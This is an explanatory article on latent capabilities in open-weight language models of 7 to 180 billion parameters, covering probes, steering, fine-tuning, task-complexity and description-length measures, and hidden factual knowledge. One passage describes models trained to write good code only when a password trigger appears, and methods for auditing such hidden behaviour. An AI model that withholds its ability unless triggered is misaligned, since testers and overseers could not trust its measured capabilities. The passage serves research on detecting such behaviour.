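# Latent capabilities in open-weight language models of 7 to 180 billion parameters

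## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not show?

A latent capability of a language model is something the model can do, or information it holds, that does not appear in ordinary use. A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Its abilities depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the predictions are good. Because engineers don't choose these numbers individually and training doesn't produce a list of the resulting abilities, people learn what a model can do by testing it. A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several, including an unlucky generation, an ambiguous question, and a script that misreads the answer.

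A model's default behaviour is what it does under a plain prompt, and elicitation is any method of getting it to do more. The gap between default and elicited behaviour matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the people who test a model before release may try less hard than someone who downloads it afterwards. Most experiments use models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and far fewer use larger ones, up to about 180 billion.

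### From a prompt to one answer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation step by step, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of a concrete example, gpt-oss-120b.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of 2,880 numbers, the token's first hidden state. The hidden states then pass through 36 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention mixes some information from earlier positions into each position, so the hidden state for "she" can reflect a name three sentences back. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately.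 Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential view of this block as a memory, in which one set of weights detects patterns and, when a pattern is present, the block adds a corresponding list of numbers to the hidden state.

Both steps add to the hidden state and neither replaces it, so after layer $\ell$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell .$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that it is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer pass information to one another across layers. Whatever the model has computed about a prompt has to travel through it, which is why much of the search for latent capabilities happens there.

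A language model produces words only after its last layer. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the model multiplies the hidden state after that layer by a matrix to get one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The program running the model either draws one token according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, then appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

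For each token of text, gpt-oss-120b computes 36 successive hidden states, or roughly 104,000 numbers, which overlap heavily because each state is the previous one plus an addition. It then outputs one of 201,088 possible tokens, which carries at most about 18 bits. Information can fail to reach the output in several ways. A fact may be stored in the weights, but nothing in the prompt matches the pattern that would bring it into the hidden state. It may reach the hidden state in a middle layer, but in a form that the final matrix does not convert into the right word. Or the right word may get a decent probability and not be sampled. Researchers can inspect the intermediate states directly. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes translating the hidden state of any layer into vocabulary terms, as if that layer were the last.

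### Base models, post-training and open weights

Developers train these models in two stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first, pre-training, as next-token prediction on a huge body of text, 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model in the family. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it does not yet follow instructions and may respond to a question with more questions.

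Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on requests paired with good responses. The next step usually trains it on preferences. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Llama 2 chat models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The paper includes a fine-tuning example that pairs a request for a brutal, sweary roast with a polite refusal. Training on such pairs changes when the model writes insults, but does not guarantee that it loses the ability to write them.

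Accounts differ on how much of an assistant's skill was already in the base model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, places the foundations in pre-training and treats supervised fine-tuning as adaptation. Meta credits post-training with adding new capabilities, such as tool use, and with strong gains in coding and reasoning. The best way to settle the question for a given skill is to compare the same model before and after each training stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) makes this possible for Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B by providing the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b only in its post-trained form, so outsiders cannot make this comparison for it.

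Open weights make such work possible. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* applies the term to releases in which the developer makes a model's core parameters public. The training data usually stay private. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which summarises a September 2026 report by Mozilla, none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted came with its full data recipe. Without the data, a researcher can inspect every parameter but cannot check whether a particular fact was in the training text.

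With a closed model, a user sends text and gets text back. With open weights, researchers can also record the hidden states, change them while the model runs, or continue training the model. OpenAI therefore argues in its model card that testing of an open release should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from hidden states. Most probes are linear: they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compare it with a threshold. A probe that works on new texts shows that the property is there in an accessible form, though the model itself may make no use of it. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite hidden states as a few active features from a large dictionary, serve when researchers do not know in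 advance which property to look for.)

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states while it runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. They often compute it by averaging the hidden states from texts that have a property and subtracting the average from texts that lack it. Adding too large a vector mostly produces gibberish. Steering does not change the weights, so a skill that appears under steering draws on what the model had already learned in training.

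Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA, a variety that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a square matrix with 2,880 rows and columns, or about 8.3 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin matrices, 2,880 by 8 and 8 by 2,880, and add their product to the original. The two thin matrices have 46,080 trainable numbers in total, one for every 180 in the original matrix.

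### How large these models are

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | all |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | all |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 116.8B | 5.1B |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176B | all |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180B | all |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55B |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104B |

The last column depends on the model's architecture. Llama, the multilingual *BLOOM* (2022) and Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, are dense models, which use all their weights on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. A layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts and uses four at a time. The total parameter count therefore includes every weight in the file, while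 the active count includes only the weights used for one token.

A model's size can mean its total number of weights or the amount of computation it does per token. gpt-oss-120b does less computation per token than the smallest Llama 2 model, but it has sixteen times as many weights in which training could have stored information. The experts that are idle for one token are used for others, so they are not a reserve of unused capability. It is therefore ambiguous to ask whether bigger models have more latent capabilities without specifying the measure of size.

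By late 2026, models of 7 to 180 billion parameters are small compared with the largest ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot released the weights of its successor in November, and that model has the same total, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This total is more than fifteen times the size of Falcon 180B, though the 104 billion active parameters would fit inside the range. Amazon's Ergo, described in Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, also has over a trillion parameters.

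Cost is a large part of why research has stayed with smaller models. A single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory can run gpt-oss-120b, whereas Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware. Smaller models are also less capable. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one graphics processor is 23 points below the top of a widely used composite index, where the leading models score in the low sixties. A finding about a 7B model may carry over to models of Kimi's size, but researchers would have to test that.

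### Four kinds of latent capability, and an impostor

Researchers use "latent" and "dormant" for at least four things, and a method that finds one can be useless for another.

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. For example, it may get the year of a poet's death wrong when asked directly, but right when the question is phrased like an encyclopedia entry. The weights are the same in both cases, but only the second wording brings the stored association into the hidden state. The natural test is to reword the question. Offering four possible answers is a weaker test, because random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

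*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability on a task as the probability $p$ that the model solves it, and separates tasks where success is practically impossible from those where it is reliable, with an unstable range between. If $p$ is 5%, a single attempt will probably fail, and a tester will record that the model cannot do the task. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 64% for twenty attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts is called pass@k. It overstates a model's ability on tasks that can be guessed, because ten coin tosses will give the right answer to nearly every yes-or-no question at least once. It also assumes that somebody can pick out a correct answer from the failed attempts.

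More sampling may not reveal information that is in a model's hidden states but never reaches its output. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models register what outside help a user's request calls for before they start to write. Linear probes trained on 1,600 queries, using hidden states from four families of open-weight models, recovered the requirement with high accuracy. The same models were significantly less reliable when asked to classify the same queries in words. The comparison is a little uneven, because the probe learned the categories from 1,600 labelled examples. The hidden states also encode the query itself, so some of what a probe finds may be its own inference from the wording, which the model never made.

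Some behaviours appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. For example, a developer can train a model to write good code when the prompt includes a password and bad code otherwise. The model can write good code reliably, but a tester who does not know the password will not see it do so. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since a vocabulary like that of gpt-oss-120b allows about eight quadrillion sequences of just three tokens. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that do not need the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and Woodworth, 2026) studies one such method, which trains only a few of the model's parameters.

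A skill that a model lacks but learns quickly can be mistaken for a latent capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates the two by method, calling a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This test is clear, but it settles by definition what looks like a question of fact, whether the model already had the capability. Fine-tuning sometimes brings out what was already there. If a base model starts to answer history questions after training on two hundred exchanges about cookery, it cannot have learned the history from those exchanges. If a researcher instead invents a rule that every reply must end with the number of vowels in the question, a model might also follow it after two hundred examples. That model did not have the rule before training, even if it could already count and recognize vowels.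 Both models would have improved about as fast, on about as much data, and their scores would look much the same on a chart.

Most real cases fall somewhere between training that teaches a model a new capability and training that brings out one it already had. A model that solves algebra problems after training on two hundred worked solutions may have learned a method, or may only have learned when to use one it already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* proposes distinguishing the two by how many parameters the training has to change.

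## How can one tell bringing out a capability from teaching it?

A model's scores before and after fine-tuning can't show whether the training taught a skill or only brought it out, so several groups have tried to measure how much information the training has to add. Asking a French speaker to answer in French takes only a short note, far less information than teaching someone the language. By the same reasoning, if a few hundred bytes of added information turn a failing model into a competent one, most of the skill must already have been in the model, because so few bytes couldn't contain it.

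### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65B-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and put together the rest by hand. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model could hold a conversation although the 1,000 examples contained none, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

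Such results led Zhou and colleagues to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pre-training". Under this hypothesis, alignment, the training that makes the model an assistant, only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

Their main evidence was about which answers people prefer, though, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked at tasks with right answers instead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school-level maths word problems from GSM8K. The first copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's own prompt, it preferred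 those of the less accurate first copy 84.4% of the time and those of the second 0.24% of the time.

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, from 7B to 70B parameters, on growing numbers of examples. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant fitted to each model and task. With $b = 5$, ten times as many examples multiply the score by about 1.6. This trend must eventually stop, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. GPT-4o sorted the Llama 3 models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

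Fewer reasoning errors are weaker evidence of teaching than they seem, since the paper allows that the model may only have learned to apply its existing reasoning better. The paper gives a clearer case with questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data end, so the model could not have stored the facts. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A copy trained on multi-step question answering, with no later news in its training data, answered 32% correctly. Some of the extra correct answers must be good guesses or inferences from older knowledge, so post-training improved the score without supplying the facts.

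### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame much of this dispute on undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They report that Raghavendra and colleagues and Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both object that if a model contained the capability for a task, a little fine-tuning should bring it to its top score, and on many tasks it doesn't.

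Their replacement for the vague words is a length. A task $T$ consists of inputs, such as maths problems, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches an average score of at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

This program has to contain everything it uses. For GSM8K at 90% that means enough English to read the problem and enough arithmetic to solve it, so it is presumably very long. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights $\theta$ free of charge. The difference,

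$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta),$$

is the information the model contains about the task at that level. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high $C(T_\delta)$ and a low $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. They generalise Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and no algorithm can find that program in every case. Researchers can only write a program, measure its score, and conclude that the complexity of reaching that score is at most the program's length. A short program that works therefore proves that the model needed little added information, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The unconditional $C(T_\delta)$ is even harder to estimate, because that requires a compact program that solves word problems without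 a language model. Upper bounds on two numbers also don't bound their difference, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate only the conditional quantity.

The programs take three forms. Some contain a prompt, with or without an explanation of the task. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and others contain the weights of a trained LoRA adapter. Text in a program is compressed using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well adds very little to the program's length. Standard Python libraries count as part of the machine and add nothing. Only the program's final length counts, not the effort of finding it.

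The models were SmolLM3 3B, from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Besides GSM8K, the tasks were English-to-French translation, scored by BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation), and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys rules such as "use only lowercase". With no help, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. These are some of the points that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report for programs added to the pre-trained models:

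| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| OLMo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 KB) | 78.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 KB) | 67.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4% |

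A 545-byte program raises OLMo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%, and it is too small to contain the answers. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the program has about 3.3 bits for each, but writing down a number between 0 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Even if it stored only the 952 answers needed for that score, it would have 4.6 bits for each, with none left to record which problem each answer belonged to.

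Much of the program is also overhead. For the prompting methods, which produced most of the shortest programs, the Python script alone takes 3,704 bits. If this program came from a prompting method, only 654 bits (82 bytes) remain for the prompt, or about half a bit per test problem.

A low conditional complexity shows that the model already holds what it needs for the task, but this could be a general method or a set of memorised answers. If the pre-training data contained the test problems or close copies of them, the answers could be in the weights, and a short prompt would bring them out just as it brings out a method.

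Lengthening the program brings diminishing returns. OLMo 3 32B gains 6.2 points from a program some 275 times as long, and the researchers could not do much better than 78.4% with any length they tried. They base their reply to the critics on this pattern. Each statement about complexity comes with its own $\delta$, so a short program may bring a model to 72% even if reaching its ceiling takes a much longer one. Stated this way, the hypothesis is compatible with the critics' power laws. The reply works, but it defends a more modest claim than the one Zhou and colleagues made. They said that almost all capabilities come from pre-training, while the reply supports only the claim that short programs can reach a good deal of performance on many tasks.

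The last row of the table shows how loose an upper bound can be. Fifty billion bits is about enough to store SmolLM3's weights, at 16 bits for each of 3 billion parameters. But by the paper's figure, the training set that produced those fine-tuned weights compresses to roughly 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle rebuild much the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length.

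### Before and after post-training

The same method can show which stage of training supplied a skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the GSM8K and IFEval measurements on randomly initialised, pre-trained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 3B and OLMo 3 7B. No program they tried brought the random OLMo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pre-trained model reached 67.6%. On IFEval, the random model reached 26.6% and the pre-trained model 68.5%. The random model presumably scored higher on IFEval than on GSM8K because nonsense can satisfy a rule like "do not use commas".

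Post-training then raised the best scores (for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, from 58.4% to 82.8%) and greatly shortened the programs needed. The pre-trained OLMo 3 7B needed the 625 KB program in the table to reach its best GSM8K score. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte) hardly improved the scores.

The paper takes this as a measure of how post-training brings out a skill. On this view, high performance is already possible after pre-training, and post-training reduces the information a program must supply to reach it. But OLMo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, and the post-training data for both models included GSM8K and IFEval training material. The paper acknowledges that this could explain part of the effect. Some of the information that a program had to supply before post-training may have moved into the weights.

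### How few parameters

A cruder way to limit the information is to limit how many parameters training may change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* uses the restriction to audit models for hidden behaviour, while *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses it to measure how much is needed to bring out an ability. The measure is the share of the gap that $n$ trained parameters recover,

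$$R(n) = \frac{s_n - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the score before training, $s_n$ the score after training $n$ parameters, and $s_{\text{full}}$ the score after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes and 10,000 hold 20 kilobytes. Since the researchers picked the parameters at random, the result doesn't depend on finding some special switch inside the model.

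Across tasks, model sizes and families, a logistic curve fits the share recovered as the number of parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it reaches 99% at about 130,000. On such a curve, the last few points take more parameters than all the earlier ones combined, much like the jump from 72.2% to 78.4% for OLMo 3 32B. The curve also has no kink to mark where bringing out a capability ends and teaching it begins.

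Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix and trains a few numbers, shared across layers, that remix them through fixed random matrices. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

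The GSM8K gain depends on the starting point. In a second set-up, with the baseline taken from earlier work, the paper reports 88.2% before training and only 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The results on harder tests are more persuasive. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%, so 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, and Morris and colleagues note that its pre-training may have included similar problems. Llama 3 needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach equivalent scores.

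A count of trained parameters can overstate the information they hold, because a trained parameter can hold far less than its 16 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this point about compressed fine-tuning updates that take one bit per parameter. For a model of 3 billion parameters, such an update takes 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed GSM8K training data, but it can't contain more information about the task than the data did.

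### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much information a model takes in from its training data. In its setup, Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and the same training recipe. Both have the questions in a training set, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. For each question in turn, she sends Bob the answer, encoded using the current model's predictions, and both then train their copies on it. If the model gives the right answer probability $p$, sending it takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with probability close to 1 takes almost no bits, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about 10.

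The total over $n$ examples is the prequential description length, or MDL. Some of these bits would be necessary even with the fully trained model, because some answers stay hard to predict. The excess description length subtracts that part:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ before it has trained on that pair, $\theta^*$ is the final model, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss per answer on new questions. The remainder is the information from the training set that made the model better at new questions.

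Suppose a model is trained on 100 yes-or-no questions and begins by guessing, so that the first answer takes one bit to encode. If the model already has the skill and one example is enough to show which skill the task calls for, every later answer needs no bits and the EDL is 1 bit. If it has to learn the skill, and the bits needed per answer fall steadily from one to zero over the 100 examples, the EDL is about 50 bits, though both models end with perfect scores. If the answers are random, each takes one bit throughout training, as do the answers to new questions, so the EDL is zero however long the training lasts. Donoway and colleagues use this last case to check the measure, since memorising random answers teaches a model nothing general.

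A model may need one example of a task it can already do because it has several reasonable ways of responding. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which is wanted. The paper also argues that one label can provide many bits of information about the underlying rule, which is true when the label is surprising. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" provides 10 bits and eliminates all the others. But the paper also claims that the mutual information between label and rule can be as high as the rule's full entropy, even when the label has little entropy. That can't be right, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so a yes-or-no label gives at most one bit on average.

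In practice, one can tell by measuring how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. If the model already has the capability, EDL per example falls from the start because later examples add little. If the model has to learn it, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model needs to see several components of the skill before any of them helps much on new questions. Donoway and colleagues report this difference on arithmetic and reasoning tasks for Llama 3 models of 1B to 8B parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B to 14B, and the small model TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to a wider set of tasks and reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

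The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with its operator sign, and then measured how much information a related task required. Pre-teaching cut the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100 and turned the teaching pattern into the eliciting one. The researchers knew the skill was in the model because they had put it there, and the measure detected it. Few other experiments on latent capabilities have a known answer to check against, at least for natural skills. However, the models were small, and the framework covers only supervised fine-tuning. EDL also changes with the learning rate and other training details, so comparing two models means little unless they were trained with the same recipe.

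### Answer formats and the missing threshold

Some of the gain from a few hundred bytes surely comes from correcting the format of the model's output. A base model given a maths problem may continue with another problem, or reason correctly but never put its answer where the scoring script checks. Prompting with a couple of solved examples fixes both faults. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge and their 13 parameters only change its style, perhaps towards longer answers, which are known to help in maths.

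It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from learning the answer format, because none of the methods in the task complexity paper isolates format, for instance with examples that show the layout of an answer but contain wrong reasoning. The LIMA-trained copy of Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K, which suggests that a helpful manner alone does little for maths, but that copy had no practice in GSM8K's layout either. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself when measuring EDL, because easy early gains from learning the format can hide the pattern for the skill.

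If format did explain all of the rise to 72.2%, OLMo 3 32B would already have been able to do the maths, but its low starting score would be mostly a fault of the test. A model that solves a problem and lays out the answer badly has much less hidden capability than one that cannot solve the problem until someone finds the right 545 bytes, even though the program is the same length in both cases.

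It is not clear that a fixed amount of added information separates bringing out a skill from teaching one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a program length and a score that would count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between the two. Donoway and colleagues estimate how much information a small adapter can absorb before it starts to fall behind full fine-tuning. The limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when eliciting a skill and 1 bit or more when teaching one. For a LoRA adapter with 46,080 parameters, that is roughly 460 to 4,600 bits for eliciting and 46,000 or more for teaching. It is odd that a parameter's capacity should depend on what it stores, and Donoway and colleagues present the thresholds as observations that theory has yet to explain. The thresholds also come from tasks that were already fairly clear cases, and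 the pre-teaching experiment shows that a task can move from teaching to eliciting as a model learns related skills.

Even a reliable threshold would leave some cases unsettled. The invented rule of ending every reply with a vowel count takes fewer than a hundred characters to state, so it would count as a latent capability under a measure of added information. Nearly all the information was indeed already in the model, but the habit was new.

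For someone assessing the release of an open-weight model, the conditional complexity of a dangerous task may matter more than whether the capability is labelled "brought out" or "taught", because it estimates how much an outsider has to add. It doesn't include the work of finding the right addition. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so finding their 26 bytes took about 90,000 attempted solutions and an answer key to check them against.

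## Do models store facts that they fail to state?

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a music club in Manchester. The answer is Oasis. If a model names another band, its training may never have connected Oasis with the club, or the model may give the right club when asked where Oasis played its first gig and fail only when the question starts from the club. Test scores don't distinguish between these failures. More training text might supply a missing fact, but it would help less with a fact that the model has stored and can't retrieve.

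Facts are harder to test for than skills because almost any hint that leads a model to a fact could contain part of it. A 545-byte program can't hold the answers to GSM8K, but it can easily hold the name "Oasis", which takes only five bytes. Much of the disagreement about hidden knowledge is over how much of the fact the hint reveals.

### Early signs that storage and retrieval come apart

Berglund and colleagues published a well-known example, the reversal curse, in 2024. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed when given B and asked for A. Researchers commonly took this to mean that training stores an association in only one direction, and several groups proposed changes to the training data or the architecture to fix it.

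In their *Physics of Language Models* papers, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented people, wrote biographies for them and trained small models on the biographies from scratch. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could recite it but mostly couldn't answer questions about it, even after practising on questions about other invented people. The model could answer if the training text gave each biography in several wordings. So a model can memorise a text and still be unable to use the facts in it. These results come from small models and artificial data, so other methods are needed to find out how common this is in models trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

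### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) puts a model's expressed and stored knowledge on the same scale by testing whether the model can rank right answers above wrong ones. A single answer is a poor measure of either kind of knowledge, because it depends on the wording of the question and on how the software picks tokens, and it can be right by luck.

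For a question $q$, they collect plausible answers and pair every right answer $a$ with every wrong answer $\tilde a$. A scoring function $S$ gives each answer a number. The knowledge score is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher number:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. Random scores give about 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The full definition also averages over every wording of the question, but the experiment uses one wording to save computing.

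The scores can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model outputs. It can be the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, or what the paper calls P(True), which is the probability of the reply that means "correct" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal score may also use the hidden states, and Gekhman and colleagues use a linear probe. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if, averaged over many facts, the internal score gives a higher $K$ than the best external score by a statistically significant margin.

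Suppose a model gets the Boardwalk question and there are four candidate answers, two of them right. (The scores here are invented.)

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stone Roses | no | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Oasis | yes | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Happy Mondays | no | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The band Oasis | yes | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

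The probability of generating each answer orders only one of the four pairs correctly, "Oasis" over "Happy Mondays", so its $K_q$ is 0.25. P(True) orders three correctly, missing only "The band Oasis" over "The Stone Roses", and the probe orders all four correctly. The probe's $K_q$ is 0.25 higher than that of P(True), the best external score, a relative gap of 33%. If the researchers had compared the probe only with the probability of generating the answer, they would have found a gap of 300%. The evidence for hidden knowledge therefore depends on which external scores the researchers try.

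### Never produced in a thousand attempts

The experiment tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking who someone married, which company made a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Such facts are harder to guess than a country's capital, because there are only about 200 capital cities but billions of possible spouses. For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. Qwen2.5 14B graded these against the reference answer, and manual checks found that its grading was more than 99% accurate. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer had not come up, the researchers added it to the list.

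The probe beat every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its $K$ was higher than the best external score's by 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because of P(True), which was the best external score throughout. The probe's lead over the other two external scores on Llama was considerably larger. So asking Llama whether a proposed answer is right draws out a good part of what it fails to produce.

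For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. More surprisingly, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate in some of these cases, which make up 9% of all questions. The share is 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't account for many of these cases, because the marriage questions have more than 200 graded candidates each, and a random order would put the right name first less than once in 200 times.

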